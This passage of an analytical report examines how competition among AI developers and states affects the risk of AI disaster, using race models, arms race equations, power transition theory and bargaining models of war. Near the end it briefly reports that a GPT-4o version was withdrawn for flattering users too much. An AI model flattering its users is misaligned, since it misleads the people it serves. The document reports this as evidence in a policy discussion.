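A simplified race shows how such a critical number can arise. It isn't their model, but it reproduces all of these results. Each firm spends a share *q* of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. The more it spends on speed, the likelier it is to reach AGI at any moment, and if it gets there first, the probability of disaster is *q*. A safe AGI is worth *V* to the winner and nothing to the others, and a disaster costs every firm *D*. Each firm's best choice is then

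*q* = (*V* − *U*) / (2(*V* + *D*)),

where *U* is the firm's expected payoff from the race. A firm with good prospects spends less on speed, because a reckless finish would throw those prospects away. Bigger budgets bring the end of the race closer. This raises *U* if the firm expects to gain from that end, and lowers *U* if it expects to lose. So more money leads to more safety in one case and less in the other, and the switch comes at 2 + *V*/*D* firms.

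The table uses equal values of *V* and *D*, which put the switch at three firms, and a discount rate of 5 percent a year. A firm that spent everything on speed would take an average of ten years to reach AGI with the small budget and two years with the large one.

| Number of firms | Risk of disaster, small budgets | Risk of disaster, large budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 21.4% |
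| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 28.2% |
| 10 | 29.9% | 30.8% |

The case of five firms with large budgets illustrates Dziuda's point. Each firm expects to lose 13 percent of *V* by racing, but it would expect to lose 26 percent if it dropped out while the others carried on.

If the large budget is instead a fixed pool, the risk is 14.5 percent when one firm has all of it, 22.1 percent when two firms share it, 26.5 percent when four do and 29.1 percent when ten do. In this example, the number of firms matters more than the size of their budgets, except when a firm has no rival. Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

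The simplified race assumes that risk depends on the share of the budget that goes to safety. If risk depended on the amount spent on safety, firms would become safer as they grew richer, without changing their priorities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a scenario in which a lab's total compute doubles in six months, so a lab that keeps its safety share at 5 percent ends up with twice as much compute for safety. But its models also become more capable, so it may need more safety work to keep risk at the same level.

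### When one firm is richer than the other

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results concern the number of firms and the resources each firm has, so they describe an industry in which all firms get richer or poorer together. Dividing the same pool of resources unequally between two firms in the simplified race shows the effect of relative economic size.

| Division of the pool | Richer firm's share spent on speed | Poorer firm's share spent on speed | Overall risk of disaster |
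|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 22% | 22% | 22.1% |
| 2 to 1 | 20% | 24% | 21.5% |
| 9 to 1 | 17% | 26% | 18.0% |
| One firm has everything | 14% | – | 14.5% |

The poorer firm is more reckless because it expects less from the future. But it also wins less often, 37 percent of the time when budgets are split 2 to 1 and 15 percent at 9 to 1. The overall risk is therefore highest when the firms have equal budgets and falls as they become less equal. Giving one firm twice its rival's budget lowers the risk by only about half a percentage point, which is too small an effect to rely on in a model this simple.

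A larger firm may also have a commercial reason to be safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models AI providers whose costs per unit of output fall when they invest in safety, so a provider with more output gains more from investing. In one case of the model, a provider with four times the output wants twice as much safety, so it spends more in total but less per unit. A small provider may invest nothing if the safety available to everyone already exceeds what it would pay for. This incentive applies only to harms that cost the provider money, so a large firm has no such reason to prevent a catastrophe that falls mostly on other people.

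### Why two rivals can be worse than ten

A year before the joint paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. Developers in its model have no budgets. Each decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and the only downside of restrictions is that they make the developer less competitive. A disaster happens if the developer with the loosest restrictions crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance.

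A developer that is stricter than the loosest one can loosen its restrictions to match without adding any risk, and doing so raises its chance of winning. So all developers end up equally loose. Whether they can stay at a given level depends only on the developer keenest to win, because it is the first to be tempted to loosen further. Polborn measures this keenness by π, the extra disaster risk a developer would accept for each point of extra chance of winning. With π = 0.1, a developer would accept one more percentage point of disaster risk to raise its chance of winning by ten points.

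The physicist Arthur Compton's views during the Manhattan Project implied two different values of π. When he first heard that an atomic bomb might make the oceans explode, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of that, which corresponds to π = 0. Later he was willing to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million.

In Polborn's worked example, each further loosening adds the same amount of risk. The probability of disaster in the safest equilibrium is then *K*/(1 + *K*), where

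*K* = (*N* − 1)/*N*² × απ / (1 + π/*N*).

*N* is the number of developers, and α is the decisiveness of the competition. The factor (*N* − 1)/*N*² is *p*(1 − *p*) for a developer with a 1/*N* chance of winning. The same expression explains why evenly matched rivals gain most from extra speed. With more developers, a little extra strength is less likely to change who wins. The table uses π = 0.1.

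| Developers | (*N* − 1)/*N*² | Risk at α = 3 | Risk at α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 0.222 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 4 | 0.188 | 5.2% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 0.090 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A single developer would take no risk. Decisiveness (α) matters far more than the number of developers, and if it is high enough, everyone drops all restrictions even though nobody cares much about winning. At lower values of α, everyone dropping all restrictions is still always a possible equilibrium. Polborn follows the economist Jack Hirshleifer in arguing that players will naturally settle on the best equilibrium, which seems more plausible with two developers than with ten.

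The result on numbers can reverse under a different assumption about how bad a disaster is compared with losing the competition. Polborn's result holds for π up to 1, where even the keenest developer fears a disaster at least as much as it wants to win. If π is 3 and α is 1, the risk rises from 23 percent with two developers to 25 percent with three. As π grows without limit, the part of *K* that depends on *N* approaches (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75 for two, three and four developers, so extra rivals then always raise the risk. The number of rivals can also change how much a developer has to lose from a disaster. It has less to lose in a more crowded market if a disaster means losing its market share, but death is equally bad however many rivals it has.

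The models also differ in whose caution affects the risk. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes further than the others raises the risk for everyone, including itself, no matter how many developers there are. In the simplified race above, only the winner's safety matters. A firm with nine rivals will probably not win, so its own caution does little to protect it.

Finally, the developers in Polborn's model all face the same threshold, so ten equally loose systems are no more dangerous than one. If each system could fail independently, with the risks in the α = 3 column, the total risk would be 13 percent for two developers and 23 percent for ten. The shared threshold seems the hardest assumption to defend for AI, because companies train their models differently and many accidents would depend on one company's mistakes. It is easier to defend if the danger lies in a method they all use.

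Economic size can enter Polborn's model only through π, so a small state that is desperate to win sets the level of safety for everyone, just as a large one would. In Polborn's version where advancing the technology costs money, developers that care much less about winning than the others may stay behind. A rival too poor to keep up would presumably fall behind too, and its recklessness would matter less.

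### How much of the haste comes from the prize

Gan separates the contest for commercial leadership from the shared hazard, two reasons for racing that most models combine. All labs in Gan's model have equal compute, so the results apply to rivals of equal economic size. Each extra lab adds its own compute instead of taking a share of a fixed pool.

Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research. Safety gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months, the same as they would with immediate publication.

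The difference arises because a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of these, 0.25 come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from the lab counting only a third of the hazard it adds, and 7.5 from its better chance at the prize if it arrives a month earlier. Under the common rule, the threshold is just the 0.25 points from impatience.

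| | Hazard cut needed for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Duration | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest for the prize explains about 65 percent of the 69-percentage-point gap between racing and the common rule. The rest comes from labs ignoring part of the hazard they add. The 65 percent is an average over the two orders in which these causes can be removed. Removing the prize first closes 63 points of the gap, or 91 percent. If labs first have to count all the hazard they add, removing the prize afterwards accounts for only 39 percent. The order matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the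 danger finds every gain from speed three times as attractive, so the two causes reinforce each other.

These figures are illustrative. Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75 percent, which come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs match them. The 69 months are a result of the model. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause. If that risk is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest makes labs race as hard as Gan assumes. In surveys, the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, though for AI in general and not for a race at full speed.

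Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about the effect of the number of labs. In Gan's model, two labs take 28 months with a 53 percent risk, and four take 15 months with an 81 percent risk. The labs lose a commercial stake if a catastrophe occurs, so the result fits the case of a high π in Polborn's formula.

Labs offset part of the benefit of more safety spending by also putting more into capability research. If every lab has to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs raise their capability research share from 50 to 75 percent, taking the compute from customers. The risk then falls from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall to 4 percent if the labs also followed a common rule on speed. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but doesn't limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

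The two models differ on what one careful firm can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to more safety. In Gan's example, when one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the others reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would achieve. If one lab takes only a small step in Gan's model, its rivals may even speed up when the prize is small compared with the rest of what they own.

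### The paradox of power

None of these models explains why a poor rival would compete with a rich one at all. Hirshleifer (1991) observes in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones. He argues that they have reason to fight harder because they give up less production by fighting and have more to take from their rival.

In a document of the same name, Heley (2022) sets out the equations. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything that the two produce goes into a common pool, and in the simplest contest each side's share of the pool equals its share of the fighting. If the sides have 100 and 50, and they put *F*₁ and *F*₂ into fighting, the richer side receives

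*F*₁ / (*F*₁ + *F*₂) × (150 − *F*₁ − *F*₂).

The richer side moves resources into fighting until one more unit gains it as much of the pool as it loses in production, which happens when *F*₂ × pool = *F*₁ × (*F*₁ + *F*₂). The poorer side's condition is the same with *F*₁ and *F*₂ swapped. Both conditions hold only if the two sides spend the same amount on fighting and the pool equals their combined spending on it. So half of the 150 goes to fighting, with 37.5 from each side, which is 37.5 percent of the richer side's resources and 75 percent of the poorer side's. Each side ends up with 37.5, although the richer side started with twice as much.

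The two sides put equal resources into fighting only while the poorer side has enough to match the richer. If the richer side has more than three times as much, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and still spends less than the richer side. With resources of 100 and 20, the richer side spends 29 on fighting and the poorer spends 20. The richer side ends up with 42 and the poorer with 29.

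Wealth also counts for more in a more decisive contest, where the odds depend on fighting effort raised to a higher power. In the example with 100 and 50, the richer side ends up more than twice as rich as the poorer one only if that power is above about 4.3. At that power, a side that fights 10 percent harder than its rival wins 60 percent of the pool, compared with 52 percent in the simplest contest.

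The pattern also holds if the rivals compete for a separate prize and keep their other wealth. This is closer to an AI race, where most of each country's economy isn't at stake. For a prize worth 40, each would spend 10, which is 10 percent of the richer side's resources and 20 percent of the poorer side's. This is a reason to expect an economically smaller state to spend a larger share of its GDP on AI, if it has as much to gain.

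### Whether the poorer rival pays with safety

In Hirshleifer's model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting, so a poorer side that fights harder produces less. An AI developer could also compete harder by spending less on safety. To see when it would, suppose each side has to spend a fixed amount on making its technology safe before it does anything else.

If each side spends 20 on safety, less remains to fight over, and each puts 27.5 into fighting. That leaves the poorer side only 2.5 for production and the richer side 52.5. Even so, the poorer side is no more tempted to cut safety than the richer one. Leaving aside the risk of disaster, either side gains 0.5 by saving a unit on safety, because it can produce one more unit and keep half.

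This changes when safety costs more than 25. The poorer side then has nothing left for production, so everything it spends on safety reduces what it can spend on fighting. At a cost of 40, a unit saved on safety is worth about 1.02 to the poorer side and 0.62 to the richer. The poorer side is less safe because it has nothing else to cut, not because it is poorer as such.

By this reasoning, a poorer state is less likely to cut corners than a poorer company. A state that spends 1 percent of its GDP on AI can move another 0.1 percent to safety from other uses. A company that spends almost all its money on AI has to take money for safety from research or customers, unless investors are willing to give it more.

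### When some developers have more influence

In another kind of model, developers copy whoever does well instead of calculating their best choice. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates populations of up to about a thousand developers, each with a strategy of always working safely or always working unsafely. Each developer competes with its neighbors in a network and sometimes copies a neighbor's strategy. Unsafe developers work faster but may lose everything in a disaster that affects only them.

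In a short race, where the prize is close, unsafe work spreads among developers who all have the same number of connections, even where everyone would be better off without it. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, this happens at disaster risks from 33 to 78 percent. The problem is smaller when a few developers have far more connections than the rest, because these hubs tend to work safely in a short race and others copy them. In a long race, everyday profits matter more than the final prize, so the hubs prefer the faster, unsafe approach.

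Income inequality seems to drive the effect. A developer with more neighbors plays more races and so collects more winnings. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's winnings by its number of neighbors, the benefit almost disappears. They also find that making the best-connected developers safe can shift the whole population toward safety. In a long race, one highly connected developer that always works safely is usually enough, even in a population of a thousand. This gives some support to regulating only the largest companies, but the result may not carry over to frontier AI, where there are only a handful of competitors and they can do more than copy one another.

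### Whether richer societies accept less risk

A richer society may want less risk. Economists such as Charles Jones have asked how much existential risk a society should accept for faster growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The table shows the largest one-time risk of extinction that a society would accept to double its consumption, assuming that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption at the middle level of wealth.

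| Consumption, relative to the middle level | Extra consumption loses value slowly (logarithmic utility) | Extra consumption loses value quickly (relative risk aversion of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13% | 40% |
| 1 | 10% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 8.6% | 1.8% |

In the last column, a society that becomes 16 times as rich goes from accepting a 40 percent risk to accepting less than 2 percent. In the other column, wealth makes little difference. If the last column is closer to the truth, growth alone makes countries more careful, and a poorer rival has reason to take risks that a richer one would refuse.

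These figures describe a society that decides alone. Currie's bachelor's thesis points out that most of this literature assumes a benevolent planner, and instead models rivals who gain more from arriving first than second. In a race, a rich country must weigh what it could lose as well as what it could gain. If defeat would cut its consumption to a quarter of its current level, then under the last column's assumptions the country at 4 would accept an 11 percent risk of extinction to prevent this, about six times the risk it would accept to double its consumption. A country at the middle level would accept a 50 percent risk to prevent the same proportional loss.

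Existential risk can also make a society less willing to pay for safety. Tan cites Growiec and Prettner, who find that as the risk rises, people become more impatient because they count less on being alive later, and so they invest less in reducing it.

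## Arms races and power transitions between unequal states

Two older theories give relative economic size a more direct role than most AI race models do. Lewis Fry Richardson's equations describe how rival states build up arms, and power transition theory predicts when a rising state and a dominant one will fight. Neither theory includes safety, so any conclusions about cutting corners on AI safety have to be inferred from them.

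### How a smaller economy limits an arms race

Richardson's model describes how the arms of two states, *x* and *y*, change over time:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*.

Each state adds arms faster when its rival has more (*k* and *l*) and more slowly when it already has many itself (*a* and *b*, the restraint coefficients). The constants *g* and *h* are grievances, which would lead a state to arm even against an unarmed rival. Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Real governments have followed similar rules. Before the First World War, for example, Britain aimed to keep its fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

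Suppose *x* and *y* are the two states' annual military spending, and one state permanently raises its spending by $1 billion. The other eventually raises its own by *l*/*b* billion, and the first responds with another *kl*/(*ab*) billion. If *ab* is greater than *kl*, each round of increases is smaller than the last and spending levels off; otherwise, spending grows without limit.

Economic size can enter through *a* and *b* only if they stand for economic fatigue. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains that they could also stand for how fast a state moves toward the amount of arms it wants, or for bureaucratic inertia. Raine, Burghes and Borrie (2008), in *Arms Races*, take the restraint to be the cost of arms and suppose that it works over the lifetime of a parliament, so *a* would be 0.2 per year for a five-year parliament.

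If cost restrains a state, the same spending should restrain a smaller economy more, because it is a larger share of GDP. Suppose *a* is 0.2 for an economy of $4 trillion and therefore 0.4 for one of $2 trillion. Each state reacts to the other's spending with a coefficient of 0.25, and their grievances add $5 billion a year. The table shows where their spending settles.

| Economies, in trillions of dollars | Larger state's military spending | Smaller state's military spending | *ab* (*kl* is 0.063) |
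|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | $80 billion (1.6% of GDP) | $31 billion (3.1%) | 0.128 |
| 4 and 2 | $186 billion (4.6%) | $129 billion (6.4%) | 0.080 |
| 3 and 3 | $300 billion (10%) | $300 billion (10%) | 0.071 |
| 4 and 4 | No limit | No limit | 0.040 |

The smaller economy spends less in total but bears a higher burden. The first three rows have the same combined GDP, and the race becomes more expensive as the economies become more equal because *ab* falls as the product of the two GDPs rises. That product is largest when the GDPs are equal.

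The last row shows that getting richer matters too. When a challenger grows from $2 trillion to $4 trillion and its rival stays at $4 trillion, the two become more equal but also richer overall, and their arms race loses its limit. Adding a third rival can also remove the limit. Smith notes that three states can be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. In the third row, each state's restraint of 0.27 just outweighs its reaction of 0.25 to one rival, but it wouldn't outweigh the same reaction to each of two rivals.

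### The Soviet burden

The Cold War is the best-known case of a poorer state keeping up with a richer one. The CIA estimated that Soviet military programs in 1983 would have cost $235 billion at American prices, compared with American spending of $204 billion. It estimated that military spending took up about 14 percent of gross national product in the Soviet Union and 7 percent in the United States. Together, these figures suggest that the Soviet economy was a little under 60 percent as large as the American one, though this ratio is rough because the Soviet share of national product was calculated in ruble prices and the spending in dollar prices.

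The model predicts the higher burden for a smaller economy, but not the higher total. In the table, the smaller economy never outspends the larger one. The Soviet Union could do so only if it reacted more strongly, had greater grievances or felt less restraint. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* supports the last explanation. It concluded that Soviet leaders had not acted as though cost was a major factor in their military decisions, and that they funded defense well even when growth was slow. If a government can ignore the burden of military spending, economic size is a poor guide to how an arms race will develop.

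The size of the Soviet burden is uncertain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* lists the figures in circulation in 1989. The Soviet defense minister claimed 3 percent of GNP, Mikhail Gorbachev admitted to 9, American intelligence estimated 15 to 17, and an independent group, the Committee on the Present Danger, estimated 23 to 25. *Report speculates on Soviet military spending* gives a Swedish institute's earlier estimate of 10 to 15 percent. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence*, blames Soviet concealment for the lack of good measures. Greenslade, in *The Many Burdens of Defense in the Soviet Union*, describes a dispute over how to measure a defense burden. Every figure except the defense minister's is above the American 7 percent, so the Soviet burden was very probably higher, but nobody can say with confidence whether it was slightly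 higher or more than three times as high.

A high burden also doesn't show that a state is cutting corners, because the government may be taking the money from consumers or civilian investment rather than from safety work.

Evidence for the model as a whole is weak. Richardson found that the spending of the two alliances grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, as the equations predict for an unstable race. But Smith points out that the same growth could come from pressures inside each country, such as arms manufacturers seeking orders, or from both sides reacting to someone else. Smith concludes that there is limited evidence that countries react consistently to each other's spending, as Richardson's model assumes. India and Pakistan seemed to be an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both went nuclear. Parallel growth in AI budgets is also hard to interpret.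 American and Chinese spending could rise together because each country is reacting to the other, or because companies in both expect to make money.

### When a challenger catches up

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski introduced power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). In this theory, a dominant state sets the rules of international politics to suit itself and its friends. Other states industrialize later, grow faster and catch up. A challenger that is satisfied with the rules has no reason to fight, and a dissatisfied one that is much weaker has little chance of winning. War becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes roughly as powerful as the dominant state. Many scholars had held the opposite view, that equal power keeps the peace because neither side can count on winning.

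Organski and Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980) using GNP as their measure of power, so their evidence concerns economic size, not technical capability. They counted two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80 percent of the stronger's GNP. They followed pairs of leading powers from 1860 to 1975, in periods of about twenty years.

| Relationship between the two states | Pairs | Pairs that fought a major war |
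|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, without overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, with overtaking | 10 | 5 |

In this sample, equality alone never led to war, while overtaking led to war in five of ten pairs of states. If overtaking made no difference, the probability that all five wars would fall among those ten pairs would be only 1.6 percent. But this calculation treats the pairs as independent, and each world war involved several pairs at once, so the evidence comes from only a handful of wars.

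The results also changed the theory. Organski had expected the challenger to attack before it caught up with the dominant state, but in the later data, wars tended to come after the challenger had overtaken it. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) judge that research on the theory has generally made progress, but find it weakest on when transition wars begin, who starts them and what mechanism drives them. A theory of corner-cutting would need these details, because a rival that acts before parity is in a different position from one that acts after it.

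Douglas Lemke's *Regions of War and Peace* (2002) extended power transition theory to regions such as South America and the Middle East, treating them as having their own hierarchies, each with a dominant state and possible challengers. Parity and dissatisfaction made war more likely there too, although the pattern was weaker in Africa. DiCicco and Levy single out this extension as progress. In a series of studies from 1989 on, Woosang Kim added the strength of each state's allies to its own and found that rough equality between the two sides was associated with great-power war, but that overtaking made little difference. Kim's finding implies that a dangerous period could last as long as the two sides stay equal, whereas Organski and Kugler's implies that it should pass once the overtaking is over.

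The best-known version of the argument is Graham Allison's "Thucydides's Trap". Allison lists 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counts 12 that ended in war. The list includes no other pairs of states, so it can't show that rising and ruling powers fight more often than others. Both cases that began after 1945 ended without war, and nuclear weapons may explain this more than the balance of power does.

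*Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) discusses a book in which the political scientist Steve Chan criticizes both Allison and power transition theory. Chan objects that scholars draw arbitrary lines between parity and dominance, and between states that accept the existing order and those that want to change it. Patrick Rhamey, one of the theory's defenders in the discussion, concedes that researchers have not fully solved the problem of measuring dissatisfaction. In an earlier article, *So What About a Power Shift*, Chan traces some of the difficulty to disagreement over what power means.

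Later work on power transition theory defines parity as 80 to 120 percent of the dominant state's power. China's GDP is 66 percent of America's at market exchange rates and 136 percent at purchasing power parity, so China is either still below this range or already above it, depending on the measure.

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reject power transition theory more thoroughly, finding little support for its main predictions. By their account, power transitions are remarkably rare, and no state has ever dominated the others long enough to arrange the international system to suit itself. If so, the theory describes a situation that has hardly ever existed, so it is a poor basis for predicting how an AI race between the two largest economies would go.

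### Why decline can be more dangerous than parity

A different account starts from the fact that war is wasteful. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon points out that two states can always find a division of what they dispute that both would prefer to war, because a deal spares them the losses of fighting. The puzzle is why they sometimes fail to agree on one. In *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), Robert Powell argues that the danger of war depends on whether the division of benefits matches the division of power, not on whether power is equal.

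Suppose two states divide territory worth 100, and fighting over all of it would cost each of them 10.

| Challenger's chance of winning | Value of what it already has | Expected value of fighting | Would it rather fight than keep what it has? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 40 | No |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | No |
| 20% | 5 | 10 | Yes |

Parity is peaceful in the first row and dangerous in the second, and a weak challenger can be just as dissatisfied as an equal one. This clarifies what dissatisfaction means in power transition theory. It also suggests that the other state can remedy the dissatisfaction by giving the challenger a larger share, though this fails if that state misjudges how much the challenger will accept.

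A concession may also fail because the rising state can't credibly promise not to demand more later. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The declining state may then attack while it is still strong, even though both sides would do better if the rising state could keep its word.

Suppose two states divide an income of $1 trillion a year, and all present and future income is worth $20 trillion today. A war would give the winner the whole $20 trillion and cost each side $2 trillion. A declining state with a 60 percent chance of winning would expect $10 trillion from war, after subtracting its costs. If it waits, the most its rival can give it this year is $1 trillion. Next year, the rival will give the declining state only as much as that state could then expect from war.

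If the declining state expects its chance of winning to fall to 40 percent by next year, waiting is worth only $6.7 trillion, so it attacks. If it expects a fall to 59 percent, waiting is worth $10.3 trillion, so it doesn't attack. It switches to attacking when the expected loss reaches 2.6 percentage points in a year. Parity has no special role here. A state with an 80 percent chance of winning has more to protect, so it would attack if it expected to lose just 1.6 points.

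Economies rarely overtake one another that fast. If each country's chance of winning equaled its share of their combined GDP at market exchange rates, the United States' chance would fall by about half a percentage point a year at this year's growth rates. That is far too little to make it attack in this example. A breakthrough in AI could shift power much faster, so economic decline would be most dangerous if leaders expected AI to turn it into a sudden loss of power.

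### Two routes from decline and parity to cutting corners

Relative economic size could affect safety in two ways even if the capability gap stayed the same. Both are inferences from the theories, which explain war, not safety spending.

The stakes of the race may be higher when the rivals' economies are close in size. Suppose that winning would make a challenger's economy 25 percent larger. A challenger with 40 percent of the dominant state's GDP would rise to 50 percent and still be second, while one with 85 percent would rise to about 106 percent and take first place. If states care about who sets the rules, enmity should be higher in the second case because both states would mind losing more.

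In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is the capability gap and *e* is enmity. With a gap of 0.25, the risk of disaster is 17 percent at an enmity of 0.3 and 58 percent at 0.6. If economic parity raises enmity, it could therefore make a race much more dangerous without changing who is ahead in AI. But the effect could be the reverse if a much poorer state sees AI as its only chance to catch up, because it would then care most about the race when it is far from economic parity.

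The other route is fear of decline. Suppose a state that deploys its system now has a 70 percent chance of winning the race. If it wins, the system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, which a year of testing would reduce to 2 percent. The rival's system is safe. The state's enmity toward its rival is 0.5, so it values a defeat at 0.5, compared with 1 for a safe victory and 0 for a disaster.

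| Chance of winning if it tests for a year | Value of testing | Value of deploying now |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 60% | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The state tests unless it expects the delay to reduce its chance of winning by more than about 12 percentage points. The threshold is lower for a weaker rival. If its chance of winning is 30 percent, it deploys early when it expects the delay to reduce that chance by more than 5 points, because it will probably lose anyway and so gains less from making its own system safer.

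A challenger whose growth is slowing could feel the same pressure. In *Danger Zone* (2022), Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue that rising powers become most aggressive when they expect their rise to end, and they count China among them. This fits with Stafford and colleagues' model, where a laggard that may soon catch up has more reason to wait. Their argument also implies that a challenger's current GDP relative to the leader's is not enough to predict its behavior. Two challengers at 70 percent of the leader's GDP could act quite differently if one is still gaining and the other has stopped.

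But this route is doubtful when the decline is only economic, because testing takes weeks or months, while one economy overtakes another over decades. A decline of half a percentage point a year is far too slow to make either state in the example skip a year of testing. A leader losing its advantage in chips or algorithms could lose 12 points much more quickly, but that would be a change in capability rather than economic size.

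No study appears to have tested either route directly. Power transition studies count wars and arms race studies measure spending, rather than safety work. A test would have to compare how much safety work states did as the gap between their economies narrowed or widened, and separate the effect of that gap from the effects of changing technology and hostility. Old nuclear programs might provide some evidence, but the wide range of estimates for Soviet military spending suggests that it would be hard to find out what a secretive state spent on safety.

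### What nuclear weapons change

Fearon argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that relative economic size no longer determines whether a state can defend itself. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares older conflicts between major powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. How much a state cares about the outcome then matters at least as much as its size.

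AGI would undo this only if it allowed a state to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or to stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon considers both unlikely. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to work the first time, without a realistic test, against an enemy that can use decoys and hide its weapons. A state facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle bombs in. He concludes that even enormous economic growth from AGI wouldn't allow a country to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

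If Fearon is right, both incentives to cut corners become weaker. A state has less reason to fear being overtaken if its rival can't turn wealth into conquest. Nuclear weapons also make a preventive war far more expensive. In the example above, a state with a 60 percent chance of winning would have nothing to gain from a war that cost it more than $12 trillion. Fearon also expects delays between an AGI's ideas and usable weapons, since someone has to build the factories and train the forces, and these delays would make any shift in power more gradual.

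But states compete over more than survival. Fearon allows that AI could help a state seize territory that is not vital to its nuclear-armed opponent, and mentions that better targeting might matter in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. States also compete for markets and prestige, which nuclear weapons don't protect. Fearon doubts arguments that reason from superintelligence, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. It adds that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

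The same paper describes what may be the clearest example of corner-cutting by a declining state. Weaker states that are losing ground might want to let AI make nuclear launch decisions, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. A state that feared losing its ability to retaliate could accept a higher risk of accidental launch in return for a faster response. This use of AI is a prediction, though, and several governments have given assurances that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons.

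### Racing, waiting or attacking

Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks companies and countries will cut corners whatever the balance between them, because AI is hard to make safe and being first is valuable. He points out that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. He acknowledges that better methods could explain part of the fall in testing times, but if so, one would expect companies to fix more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users too much.

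Brundage's evidence comes from companies and doesn't compare equal rivals with unequal ones, so it supports the claim that competition reduces care but not the claim that parity makes this worse. He also identifies theft as a way for a poorer state to stay close to a richer rival. Experts at RAND found that the leading companies were years away from being able to stop skilled state hackers. If a company neglects security to save time, rivals can steal its models, and computing power becomes the main limit on how those rivals use them. Economic size would then matter less for inventing a system than for running many copies of it.

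Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the long one before AGI, when states can't judge one another's progress, and that a faster race would shorten this period if governments could observe it. But in the bargaining model, a faster shift in power strengthens the motive to attack first. Transparency might reduce misjudgments, but it could also show a declining state how quickly it is falling behind.

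A state in that position doesn't have to choose between racing and giving up. Karl Mueller's contribution examines preventive attack, in which a state tries to stop or slow its rival's progress with missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage or the assassination of researchers. Mueller stresses that fear of a rival isn't enough to cause an attack, because leaders must also decide that attacking would work and be worth the consequences. He groups the ways of preventing one into three strategies:

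- protecting AI facilities so that an attack would achieve little
- threatening retaliation
- reassuring or rewarding the rival so that it prefers peace.

Most of the cost of protection comes up front, and some protective measures slow AI development. Mueller observes that the more a state values being first, the more serious such delays will seem. The same pressure that makes a state skip safety tests could therefore make it neglect security, which would leave it more exposed to the attack it fears. Threatening retaliation causes less delay, but it works poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace.

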